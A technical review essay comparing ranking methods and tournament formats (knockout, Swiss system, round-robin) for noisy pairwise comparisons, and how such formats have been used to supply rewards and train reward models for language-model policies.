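Falahatgar and colleagues require a ranking in which each item has at least a 1/2 − ε chance of beating any item below it. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of $n\log n/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. Their method ranks a random sample of items, uses a noisy binary search to place each remaining item between two sampled ones, and sorts the items within each gap. The number of comparisons it uses is within a factor of $(\log\log n)^3$ of the minimum. Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018) later removed that factor in *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*.

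Selecting the best k items without ordering them lies between these two tasks. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a video site with hundreds of candidates but room for only 30. Their basic method picks a random item, compares all the others with it and sorts them into three piles: better, worse and too close to tell. If the better pile contains at least k items, the method continues only within that pile. If the better and too-close piles together contain fewer than k, it keeps both and looks for the remainder in the worse pile. Otherwise, it keeps the better pile and fills the remaining places from the too-close pile.

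A refined version matches the lower bound they prove, so the costs of the three tasks line up as follows:

$$\text{best: } \frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\qquad \text{best } k\text{: } \frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}\qquad \text{full order: } \frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

The saving from finding only the best is smaller with noise than without it. For 64 items and δ = 0.05, these expressions imply that finding the best eight takes 1.7 times as many comparisons as finding the best one, and finding the full order takes 2.4 times as many. These ratios are only a rough guide because the expressions leave out constant factors, which may differ between the tasks.

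Near-correct answers can also hide a large difference in difficulty. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, study how many comparisons it takes to recover the exact order. The cost depends on each item's gap, $\Delta_i$, which is how far the probability of the better item winning exceeds one half when item $i$ meets the neighbour it is hardest to tell apart from. Under mild conditions, the number of comparisons is proportional to

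$$\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)$$

Halving an item's gap roughly quadruples its contribution. For finding the exact best item, Ren and colleagues obtain a similar sum, but it uses each item's gap to the best item instead of to its neighbours, and $1/\delta$ in place of $n/\delta$. For finding the best k, the relevant gap is between each item and the nearest item on the other side of the cut-off.

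Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, C 60%, and so on down to H at 85%, and that the same pattern holds further down the list. Ignoring the logarithms, the sums are:

| Task | Gap that counts | Sum of 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|
| Find A | To A | 605 |
| Find the set A to D | To the nearest response across the cut-off | 1,139 |
| Order all eight | To the nearest neighbour | 3,200 |

The full order now takes over five times as many comparisons as finding A, because the annotators have to separate every pair of neighbours, including G and H. To find A, they have to separate only one such pair. Separating the top half from the bottom half takes about a third as many comparisons as the full order. If a policy produces all eight responses equally often, that split would show which ones are above its average, and training should make those more likely.

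Finding the exact best response can take many comparisons, though. If A beat B only 51% of the time, B alone would contribute 10,000 to the first sum, while the number of comparisons needed to find the set A to D would barely change. A developer who can accept either A or B avoids most of the comparisons needed to tell them apart.

All these methods choose each comparison based on earlier results. Ren and colleagues cite a crowdsourcing experiment in which such a method did almost as well as one that used a fixed dataset, with only 3% of the comparisons. Developers who choose all their pairs in advance lose this advantage.

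### How consistent the preferences have to be

The bounds for near-correct answers assume two conditions. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. The stochastic triangle inequality limits A to beating C at most 80% of the time, which is 50% plus the 10 and 20 points by which the other two rates exceed 50%. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions.

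Weakening these conditions changes the comparison between the two tasks. The table shows how the number of comparisons grows with n.

| Condition | Near-best item | Near-correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | n | n log n |
| Strong transitivity only | n | n² |
| Medium transitivity only | n | At least n² |
| Weak transitivity only | At least n² | At least n² |

The second row comes from Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017). A simple case shows why ranking takes so many comparisons without the triangle inequality. Suppose every pair is a coin toss except one, in which one item reliably beats the other. Nearly every item is then near-best, so finding one is easy. But a correct ranking must put that one pair in the right order, and the developer may have to test almost every pair to find it.

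Weak transitivity requires only that the items can be ordered so that the better of any two wins more than half the time. A wide margin against one opponent therefore implies nothing about the margin against another. Falahatgar and colleagues show that even finding a near-best item among n items can then take a number of comparisons that grows with the square of n. Medium transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C is at least the smaller of the other two margins. This is enough to make the number of comparisons grow only linearly with n.

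Human judgements of text may well violate strong transitivity, which *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) describes as often unrealistic. Suppose responses D and E are identical except that E has an obvious spelling mistake, so annotators prefer D 95% of the time. C has a different style, and they prefer it to D only 55% of the time. Strong transitivity would require them to prefer C to E at least 95% of the time, but many annotators who like D's style would probably still choose E over C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices will satisfy strong transitivity even if the choices themselves do not.

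### Thirty-two players and a fixed number of matches

Tournament organisers can usually hold far fewer matches than these guarantees require, so Sziklai and colleagues used simulations to find which format makes the best use of a limited number. Researchers have since tried tournament formats on model responses, but a simulation has a known true order to check the results against.

The study had 32 players and six models of how likely each player was to beat each other one. Three of them used the formula

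$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=0.5+\text{skill}\times\frac{\operatorname{rank}(B)-\operatorname{rank}(A)}{100}$$

with skill set to 1, 5 or 10, and with any result above 1 treated as a certain win. With skill at 1, the best player beats the worst 81% of the time. With skill at 10, a lead of five places guarantees a win. The other three models used the ratings of real competitors at a chess World Cup, in football's Champions League and at a tennis tournament in Monte Carlo.

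Sziklai and colleagues ran a million simulations of each format under each model. They used four measures: inversions, inversions weighted towards the top, the average true rank of the winner, and the average true rank of the first eight finishers. They drew the first round at random except when studying seeding.

| Format | Matches |
|---|---|
| Knockout, with matches for the lower places | 80 |
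| Eight groups, then knockouts | 112 |
| Draw and process (two knockouts with different draws) | 160 |
| Four groups, then knockouts | 176 |
| Two rounds of groups, then knockouts | 208 |
| Triple knockout (three matches per pairing) | 240 |
| Round-robin | 496 |
| Double round-robin | 992 |
| Swiss system | 16 per round |

With 80 matches each, the knockout and the five-round Swiss system were about equally good at picking the winner, but the Swiss system was better at ordering everyone. The next table shows how often it produced fewer inversions than the knockout.

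| Model | Swiss system had fewer inversions |
|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 63.5% |
| Skill 5 | 90.4% |
| Skill 10 | 93.8% |
| Chess | 56.0% |
| Football | 66.8% |
| Tennis | 71.0% |

The advantage was largest when players differed greatly in strength. In a single chess tournament the odds were only slightly better than even, because luck strongly influenced the results of both formats. The Swiss system also beat all the group formats when Sziklai and colleagues gave it the same number of matches, and its lead in ordering the players grew with more matches.

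Their explanation is that the Swiss system, like a knockout, uses earlier results to choose opponents, but a single loss lowers a player's final rank less. With 32 players, anyone who loses in the first round of the knockout can finish no higher than 17th, even after winning every later match.

Repeating matches against the same opponent helped little. The triple knockout used three times as many matches as the simple knockout but reduced inversions by less than 8%. A stronger player who wins a single match 60% of the time wins a best of three only 65% of the time. Draw and process did better than the triple knockout with fewer matches because its second knockout gives players different early opponents.

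More matches help to order the field, but they don't necessarily help the best player finish first. With skill at 10, some of the Swiss system's results got worse with more rounds, and the round-robin was surprisingly weak at picking the best player. Sziklai and colleagues suggest that every extra match is another chance for the best player to lose unexpectedly.

Seeding made little difference. When the organisers knew the true order in advance, seeding improved the results by up to 10%. Sziklai and colleagues used 900 performances from six chess tournaments to estimate how far past ratings differ from current form. With seeds that were wrong by realistic amounts, the improvement was at most 3%, and the Swiss system was still ahead. If an older reward model supplied the seeds for a set of responses, it would have to be very accurate to do much better than a random draw.

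### Why earlier work rated the Swiss system lower

In *May the best man win*, Appleton (1995) simulated several tournament formats to see which the best entrant won most often. He recommended the seeded draw-and-process format when there was time for relatively few games, and a double round-robin for closely matched players when there was time for more. Sziklai and colleagues report that the Swiss system did poorly in Appleton's study. In their own study, draw and process was not generally better than the Swiss system, even at picking the winner.

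Several differences between the two studies could explain this. According to Csató and Sziklai, Appleton's Swiss tournaments had five rounds and only 8 or 16 players. With eight players, everyone meets five of the seven possible opponents, so the leaders soon run out of close rivals they haven't played. One of his measures also broke ties for first place at random, whereas Sziklai and colleagues broke ties by the strength of each player's opponents. Neither study isolates the effect of these choices.

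Appleton measured only how often the best player won, not how accurately each format ordered the other players. Devriesere and colleagues nevertheless cite his result, together with a 2020 study by Dinh and colleagues, as evidence that the Swiss system is weak at identifying the true ranking. In the table that Devriesere and colleagues compiled, the worst format in both studies is the single knockout, not the Swiss system.

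Dinh and colleagues also reported the earlier result that three Swiss rounds without upsets settle only first and last place among eight players. The same pattern appears in larger tournaments. With 32 players and five rounds, the groups with equal wins contain 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 players, so most of the ties are in the middle.

A short Swiss tournament can't guarantee the full order, and neither can any other schedule with as few matches. Ordering eight players can take 16 comparisons even without upsets, but three Swiss rounds provide only 12. Ordering 32 players can take at least 118, but five rounds provide only 80. The middle of the ranking therefore stays unsettled partly because so few matches are played, and the uncertainty there affects neither the best player nor the worst.

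### Which opponents to pair, and for how many rounds

A Swiss tournament's ranking also depends on who plays whom. FIDE (2020), the international chess federation, lists the choice of opponents as a source of systematic error, since each player meets only a small part of the field. Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner (2021), in *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments*, compared five ways of pairing players who have the same score. They simulated 100,000 tournaments with 32 players and seven rounds. Three of the rules would pair eight tied players, listed here from the highest rated to the lowest, as follows:

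| Pairing rule | Pairs | Quality of final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Burstein | A–H, B–G, C–F, D–E | Best of the five |
| Dutch, the usual rule in major chess events | A–E, B–F, C–G, D–H | Third |
| Monrad | A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H | Worst |

A rule that pairs a random player from the top half with one from the bottom half came second, and completely random pairing came fourth. The pairing rules ranked almost the same on a measure that gives most weight to the top places, so the rules that ordered the whole field best also ordered the top best.

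Führlich and colleagues attribute the difference to upsets. The weaker player is more likely to win when the two are close in strength, and such wins make the ranking less accurate. The rules that produced the best rankings paired players as far apart in strength as the score groups allowed. Burstein's lead over the official pairing software was much larger when all the players were of similar strength, because Burstein still produced some matches with predictable results.

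The number of comparisons available explains the apparent conflict between this result and the theory of exact ranking, in which the number needed depends on how hard it is to tell neighbours apart. A developer who needs the exact order must compare close neighbours many times, because a single comparison between them is little better than a coin toss. With only a few comparisons per response, comparing responses that are further apart gives more reliable information. Comparing only neighbours was also the worst of the three designs in the earlier calculation of connectivity.

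The Burstein rule requires some prior knowledge of the players' strengths. In these simulations, the typical error in a player's rating was between 40 and 80 points, while the players' true strengths spanned 800 points. An old reward model may be much less accurate about a new policy's responses. The ratings also broke some ties in the final order, so the results don't show how well the rule would work with poor ratings.

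Adding rounds improves the ranking by less and less. Csató and Sziklai simulated team chess tournaments with between 3 and 12 rounds, running each design 40,000 times. In one version, a strong team faced 15 equally matched weaker teams, winning 71.5% of its matches, drawing 18.4% and losing 10.1%. They describe raising its chance of finishing first from 67% to 71% as difficult, even though it was the clear favourite. The extra rounds also raised the chance that the tournament was decided before the last round from 3.3% to more than 5.6%.

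That loss of suspense matters to spectators but not to a developer collecting preferences, who only has to weigh the extra accuracy against the cost. The 2026 study didn't simulate any other formats. Its claim that the Swiss system gives the best ranking for a given number of matches comes from the earlier study by Sziklai and colleagues.

### What remains of the belief

A knockout finds the best entrant in relatively few matches, even fewer than the equal match counts in the 32-player study suggest. The study's knockout had 80 matches only because the losers played on for the lower places. An ordinary knockout has 31, and the other 49 can't change the winner. The knockout therefore did as well as a five-round Swiss tournament at picking the winner, with fewer than half as many matches that could affect who won. Similarly, at most 63 of the 160 matches in draw and process affect who wins.

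This advantage doesn't extend far below first place. With a random draw and no upsets, only 5.6 of the best eight players reach the last eight on average, because the others meet someone better in the first two rounds. A knockout would suit a developer who wants a single response for best-of-n, but not a developer who needs the top 40% in the right order.

An ordinary knockout orders everyone but the winner badly. Van Hecke (2013), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation of Chess Tournament Classification Systems*, simulated 16-player tournaments in which the stronger player always won, and gave players knocked out in the same round the same average place. The squared errors in the players' final places added up to 184 on average for the knockout, compared with 60 for a four-round Swiss tournament. But the Swiss tournament had 32 matches and the knockout had 15, so part of the Swiss tournament's lead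 came from the extra matches.

The Swiss system's main advantage over other formats of the same length is in ordering the whole field, though it is weakest in the middle of the ranking. It has no clear advantage in finding the winner, partly because it gives the players at the bottom as many matches as those at the top. Sziklai and colleagues suggest that organisers who need only the top places might be able to drop some matches and keep a similar accuracy, but they didn't test such a schedule.

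## What happened when tournament formats supplied the training signal

Simulated tournaments measure how well a schedule ranks its entrants, but only a training run can show whether a better ranking produces a better policy. Researchers have done such runs with language models as judges, which makes it practical to compare responses during training. Several researchers also skip the reward model and turn the tournament results directly into rewards. *ArenaRL*, whose rule for turning ranks into advantages was described earlier, has the fullest test of different formats.

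### Why ArenaRL uses comparisons

Zhang, Chen and colleagues wanted to train policies on tasks with no single right answer, such as planning trips and writing research reports. The usual method has a language model score each response separately. They argue that as a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike and their scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. In one group of responses they examined, rescoring a response changed its score about as much as scores differed between responses. GRPO then makes this worse by standardising the scores within each group, so scores between 0.84 and 0.86 produce advantages as large as scores between 0 and 1.

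In this method, a judge reads two responses side by side and scores both against a rubric. Each comparison takes two calls to the judge, one for each order of the responses, and the two sets of scores are added so that any preference for the first or second position cancels out.

Ranks amplify small differences too, so the method can only help if comparisons put responses in a more accurate order than separate scores do.

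The results suggest that tournament formats train a better policy than separate scores do. On travel planning, GRPO with separate scores ended with a win rate of 16.4%, the same as before training, while the tournament method reached 41.8% with 16 responses per prompt. On a set of writing benchmarks, GRPO averaged 73.6 and the tournament method averaged 80.3. However, the judge that gave separate scores read only the final answers, while the tournament judge also read the reasoning and tool calls, such as map searches. Some of the improvement may come from that extra material.

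### Five formats with groups of eight

To choose a format, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with each of five. The model had already learned from examples of travel planning. For each prompt it produced eight responses, which competed in one of these ways:

- **Anchor.** One response, the anchor, comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word. The other seven come from more random sampling. Each meets only the anchor, and the judge's scores determine the order.
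- **Swiss system.** Three rounds, ranked by wins and then by the wins of each response's opponents.
- **Double elimination.** A response goes out after its second loss. The draw is random.
- **Seeded knockout.** The anchor's seven comparisons supply the seeds for an ordinary knockout. Responses that go out in the same round are ranked by their average scores.
- **Round-robin.** All 28 pairs, ranked by wins.

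The test had 250 travel prompts, 50 for each of five kinds of task. Two language models, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet, compared the trained policy's answers with reference answers from strong proprietary models. Qwen3-Max had also judged the matches during training. The table's last column gives the average win rate on the four tasks other than searching for nearby places.

| Format | Comparisons per prompt | Mean win rate, five tasks | Nearby-place search | Mean of the other four |
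|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout offers the best trade-off because it almost matches the round-robin with half as many comparisons. They attribute the Swiss system's weaker result to a lack of good seeds or too few comparisons.

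The last two columns make that conclusion look less secure, because nearly all of the difference between formats comes from nearby-place search. On the other four tasks combined, the formats finish within 1.5 points of one another, and the seeded knockout is last. All five formats nearly double the starting win rate on those four tasks, including the anchor format, which uses only seven comparisons.

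With only 50 search prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, which can't easily explain the 27-point gap between the Swiss system and the seeded knockout. Either the format matters for this task or training runs vary a lot on it. Repeated runs could separate the two explanations, but the researchers report one result per format, without error bars. Over all 250 prompts, a win rate of around 30% has a standard error of about three points, so chance in the test alone could account for much of the five-point spread in the overall means.

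Even if the differences are real, they don't isolate the effect of the pairings, because the number of comparisons also varies fourfold across formats. The paper lists N log N comparisons for the Swiss system, or 24 for eight responses, but the rounds it describes add up to 12, slightly fewer than in either elimination format. Only one elimination format is seeded, and there is no unseeded single knockout to compare it with. In the sports simulations, realistic seeding improved results by 3% at most, so seeding is a doubtful explanation for a large gain.

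The anchor and elimination formats use the judge's numerical scores to separate responses, whereas the Swiss system and the round-robin use only wins. This probably hurts the Swiss system most, because three rounds leave two groups of three responses tied on wins. The training rule still gives each place a different advantage, as if the order within each group were meaningful.

The cleanest contrast is between the anchor format and the seeded knockout, which begins with the same seven comparisons and then adds seven knockout matches. Those added matches raised the mean win rate by 4.7 points. The researchers didn't try any other use of the seven matches, so it isn't clear that a knockout was the best one.

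### More responses or more comparisons per response

The number of responses in each group mattered more than the format. With the seeded knockout, the mean win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. Going from eight to 16 responses slightly lowered the win rate on nearby-place search, from 69.9% to 66.1%, but raised the average on the other four tasks from 23.2% to 35.7%.

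A seeded knockout of 16 responses takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round-robin of eight. Although the knockout ranks responses only roughly, it gave a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 32.9% for the round-robin. This result supports using a format with fewer comparisons more strongly than the small differences at a fixed group size do. However, the policy must write twice as many responses for the larger group, and each update also learns from twice as many. The larger group may still be worthwhile where responses are easy to generate and judgements are hard to obtain.

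*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead repeats the whole tournament. The judge compares several responses at a time and picks a fixed number to advance. Winners earn points in each round, and a response's reward is its total points across all the repeats. Each round starts with a shuffle, so repeating the tournament reduces the effect of a bad draw, as it does in the draw-and-process format.

### Swiss pairs with fitted scores

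*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Swiss-style pairings to train agents that fix software bugs, but ranks the attempts with a Bradley-Terry model instead of counting wins. Automatic tests only show whether a fix works, so without the ranking, the policy would learn nothing from eight failed attempts at a bug, even if some came much closer than others.

The method has the policy judge its own attempts, with the correct fix as a reference. The policy compares only attempts with the same test result and rates each preference as slight, clear or strong. Stronger preferences get more weight in fitting the Bradley-Terry model. With eight attempts, the method runs five rounds, or 20 of the 28 possible comparisons. In the main version, it adjusts only the scores of failed attempts, by at most 0.15 in either direction, so no failed attempt can score as well as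 a successful one.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the problems when trained this way, compared with 32.1% after the same amount of training on test results alone. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random adjustments of the same size didn't help, so the ranking itself seems to matter.

The method also ignores the middle of the ranking, where the Swiss system is weakest. Any attempt whose fitted score is within half a standard deviation of the group's average gets no adjustment. With eight evenly spaced scores, that excludes the attempts ranked fourth and fifth. Adding this step raised the share of problems solved from 32.0% to 32.6%, and smoothing the remaining adjustments raised it to 33.2%. But results varied by about a percentage point between evaluation runs of the same policy, so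 these gains are too small to show that ignoring the middle helped.

Wu and colleagues didn't compare their Swiss schedule with any other. With five rounds, the schedule is also close to a round-robin, and with six attempts it is a full round-robin, since five rounds of three matches cover all 15 pairs. Their results support training on comparisons but can't show that Swiss pairings are better than random ones.

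### A simulation of Swiss pairing

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos compared Swiss with random pairings, though only in a simulation. They drew true values for 100 items from a normal distribution and simulated noisy comparisons between the items, allowing ties. They then estimated each item's value with several methods and measured how well the estimates correlated with the true values.

Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, replaces the usual rule of pairing items with similar scores. It estimates the probability $p$ that one item beats the other, and prefers pairs with a large value of

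$$p\,(1-p)$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of a comparison's result is largest, at 0.25, when both sides are equally likely to win, and falls to 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this variance is also the amount of statistical information that one result gives about the difference between two scores.

The researchers report that Swiss InfoGain beat random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model, and even beat comparing all 4,950 pairs, which gave a correlation of about 0.96. They say it did this with a ninth of the data, because every method in this fixed-budget experiment except the all-pairs ones is supposed to have used around 550 comparisons. But it is unclear how many Swiss InfoGain used, since in the next experiment, which also had 100 items, it needed "on average, fewer than 2500 pairs".

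Their efficiency figures suggest that Swiss InfoGain used 2,500 comparisons rather than 550. They say that comparing all pairs repeatedly took more than 15,000 comparisons to overtake it, and they report a data saving of 83% for Swiss InfoGain. For random pairs, the figures are 17,500 and 86%. Those percentages are correct for 2,500 comparisons, but with 550 the savings would be 96% and 97%. The published pseudocode doesn't show which number is right, because it has no step that limits the number of pairs in a round.

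If 2,500 is right, Swiss InfoGain had about half as much data as a full set of pairs and over four times as much as the other methods, though it was meant to have the same amount as they did. It would still be efficient. An ordinary Swiss tournament, which used about 500 comparisons, also beat random pairs at that budget, but by a smaller margin.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also tried to correct the Swiss system's weakness in ordering middling items. They used half the comparisons on random pairs, hoping to separate these items before the Swiss rounds began. At around 550 comparisons, this did worse than random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model.

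The simulation used no reward model or policy. Each item had its own rating, so the simulation couldn't test whether the chosen pairs would help a model score new responses. Correlation over all 100 items is also a poor measure of accuracy at the top, since swapping the best two would barely change it. The study therefore supports Swiss pairing for estimating a full set of scores, but it didn't test whether those scores would train a better policy.

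### Training a reward model on knockout results

*T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how the developers of a Russian-language model trained a reward model on the results of knockout tournaments. Several language models answered the same instruction, and another language model judged the matches between their answers. The developers paired models of similar size and type so that the reward model would learn from close contests. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the developers discarded pairs where the order affected the verdict.

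They also added inferred pairs, whose order follows from a chain of results. They give the total number of pairs from n entrants as

$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2 n$$

This is correct if it includes the inferred pairs. With eight entrants, the formula gives the 12 pairs that the knockout decided in the earlier example, seven from matches and five by inference. Each round contributes four pairs. The four first-round matches settle one each, the two semi-finals settle two each, and the final settles four by placing the winner above everyone in the other half of the draw.

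These pairs give much more information about the top answers than the bottom ones. The winner is the preferred answer in seven of the 12 pairs, compared with seven of 28 in a round-robin. The runner-up is preferred in three of the 12. The four first-round losers are never preferred, and no pair compares two of them.

Adding the inferred pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2 from 53.3% to 58.7%, with gains in all five categories. With eight entrants, the inferred pairs enlarge the dataset by 71% without further judging, so the gain may be due as much to the extra data as to anything special about the pairs. But inferring pairs also means that one wrong result in the final can put up to four pairs in the wrong order.

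The full-size reward model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 69% on the benchmark, about the same as the best public models tested. It did better at choosing among eight responses. In a chat test, the responses it scored highest won 92.7% of comparisons and those it scored lowest won 70.5%, compared with 90.5% and 74.4% for the next best reward model. Training data with so many comparisons between the winner and the rest might be expected to produce this result, but the competing models differed in size, training data and language. The developers didn't train a second reward model on random pairs judged by the same model, which would have shown the effect of the knockout format.

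The reward model scored 16 responses to each of 100,000 instructions, and a policy learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each set. Again, no policy was trained with a differently built reward model for comparison.

### Choosing one answer

A knockout is almost as good as a round-robin for picking a single answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces judges that reason at length before choosing between two responses. The researchers tested these judges on selecting one of eight answers to each mathematics problem, using both a knockout and a round-robin with Elo ratings. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a win raises a player's rating more if the opponent was stronger.

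| Judge | Verdicts per pair | Knockout | Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8, majority wins | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | 8, majority wins | 90.4% | 90.5% |

A full round-robin gains the last 0.1 to 0.3 points but takes four times as many comparisons as a knockout. Using the extra comparisons to repeat the knockout's pairings gives a similar improvement. With eight verdicts per pair, the knockout takes 56 verdicts and slightly outperforms a single round-robin, which takes 28.

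For reinforcement learning, the researchers chose Elo ratings because they wanted a score for every response. They drew four random opponents for each response in a group of eight, for a total of 32 matches. A full round-robin takes only 28, but because random draws can repeat a pairing, they cover about 23 different pairs on average. The trained policy improved steadily on two tests of scientific and general knowledge. The researchers didn't train a policy on knockout results, so the only direct comparison between the two formats is in selecting answers, where Elo ratings had a small advantage.

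Neither tournament format was the best way to select a proof in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o3 model wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts gave each of the 464 proofs a grade out of seven. The researchers then tested how well different methods picked the best of the 16 proofs for each problem, using o3 as the judge each time.

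Their own method scores each proof separately, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median of five scores. The proofs it picked had an average expert grade of 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect selection would have achieved. The method beat both a knockout and a round-robin at every group size, though both tournaments did better than random selection. Selecting proofs by a simple judgement of correct or incorrect gave an average of only 2.48.

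For 16 proofs, a round-robin takes 120 comparisons and a knockout takes 15, while Ma and colleagues' method takes 80 separate scores. They describe tournaments as much more computationally demanding than their method, which is true of the round-robin but not the knockout.

This seems to contradict *ArenaRL*, where the policy learned almost nothing about travel planning from separate scores. The difference may lie in the marking scheme, which lists what each step of a proof is worth. Without the scheme or a reference solution, the separate scorer did significantly worse. The proofs probably also varied more in quality than a well-trained travel planner's responses, which would make their separate scores easier to tell apart. If the tournament judges had no marking scheme, the result may reflect the value of the scheme more than the difference between scores and comparisons. The experiment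 also tested selection, so it doesn't show which method would train a better policy.

### When preferences run in a circle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mistakes alone can cause this. If three responses are equally good and each verdict is a coin toss, a circle appears a quarter of the time. If their Bradley-Terry scores are spaced one point apart, it still appears about 13% of the time. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict tends to remove these circles. But a judge can also have a stable circular preference, for example if it judges one pair on accuracy and another on style, and repetition won't remove that.

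Suppose that A, B and C form a stable circle and each of them beats the other five responses. The formats handle this differently:

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Knockout | The two that meet first eliminate one of themselves, and the third then wins |
| Double elimination | The same winner, because rematches repeat the earlier results |
| Swiss system, three rounds | The same winner as a knockout with the same pairings among unbeaten responses |
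| Round-robin | All three finish level, with six wins each |
| Anchor | The circle stays hidden, because at least one of the three pairs never meets |

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner of a knockout depends on the draw. C wins if A and B meet first, and A wins if B and C meet first. Seeding makes the outcome predictable but no more meaningful. In *ArenaRL*'s bracket for eight, the first and third seeds are in one half and the second seed is in the other, so if these three beat each other in a circle, the second seed always wins.

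Inferred pairs make the problem worse. When A beats B and C beats A, the method in *T-pro 2.0* adds a pair in which C is better than B, even if the judge would have chosen B. This always produces one false pair when the judge's preferences among the best three responses form a circle.

A round-robin at least reveals the circle, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to its results gives the three responses equal scores. A rule based on ranks still has to order them arbitrarily. As with swapped neighbours, this changes the direction of an update only if the three are in the middle of the group.

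Scores always have an order, so a judge that scores each response separately can't produce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model also assigns scores, so fitting one to circular preferences hides the inconsistency without resolving it.

How often a language-model judge's preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) matters a great deal for knockouts, but neither *ArenaRL* nor *T-pro 2.0* gives a rate for its judge. The round-robins in *ArenaRL* and *Reward Reasoning Model* could be used to calculate one without new comparisons. Each round-robin of eight contains 56 groups of three, and the rate is the share of those groups that are circular.

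### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained reward models on equal numbers of comparisons from different tournament formats and then used those models to train policies. *ArenaRL* trained policies with different formats, but with unequal numbers of comparisons and no reward model. *T-pro 2.0* trained a reward model, but with only one format.

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) uses a tournament to choose between reward functions instead of responses. The researchers had a language model write ten reward programs for tasks such as exploring a partly hidden environment, and trained a separate policy with each. A judge then compared recordings of the policies in up to five Swiss rounds, and the leading programs guided the next revisions. The researchers found that selection by tournament contributed to the results. This judge's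 mistakes affect which reward program survives, rather than what a reward model learns about individual responses from preference data.

With an equal budget, a developer would also have to choose between covering more prompts and ordering more pairs per prompt. With eight responses per prompt, 84 comparisons are enough for 12 knockouts, seven three-round Swiss tournaments or three round-robins. If the judge made no mistakes and the pairings matched the earlier example, then counting inferred pairs, the knockouts would settle 144 pairs, the Swiss tournaments 168 and the round-robins 84. The developer could instead compare one pair of responses for each of 84 prompts, which is close to ordinary practice. Because a reward model has to score responses to new prompts, this might work better than all three tournaments, and a fair experiment would have to include it.

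## Which ranking errors damage the trained policy

Even without that experiment, we can calculate which ranking errors a set of comparisons most needs to prevent. A reward model may misorder the best responses among themselves, misorder the rest, or rank a mediocre response among the best. Under strong optimisation, the third error does by far the most damage, and a reward model can make it while ordering nearly every pair correctly.

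### The cost of each error

The calculation uses the setting of Zhang and colleagues' theorem. True rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and training multiplies the probability of a response with proxy score $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. The table gives the trained policy's average true reward for four reward models. In the last row, responses with true rewards between 0.45 and 0.55 swap scores with the top tenth, and the order within each group stays the same.

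| Reward model's ranking | Pairs in the right order | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.582 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Top tenth reversed | 99% | 0.582 | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 19% | 0.469 | 0.642 | 0.974 |
| Top tenth exchanged with middle tenth | 84% | 0.557 | 0.619 | 0.533 |

Integrating over the ranking at β = 0.1 shows that the top tenth of scores supplies 63.2% of the policy's output. Reversing the order within that tenth lowers the average true reward of this output from 0.958 to 0.942, which reduces the policy's overall average by 0.010. The loss from this error cannot exceed 0.1, because every response in the group has a true reward between 0.9 and 1.

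Reversing the order of the bottom nine tenths of responses does less damage under stronger optimisation, as in the earlier calculation for the top-only view. The loss falls from 0.258 at β = 0.1 to 0.006 at β = 0.02, although the reward model misorders four out of five pairs in both cases.

After the exchange, the 63.2% of output with the highest scores is worth 0.45 less than it should be, a loss of 0.284. The excellent responses now have middling scores and make up only 0.7% of the output, so they offset 0.003 of that loss. Stronger optimisation makes this error worse.

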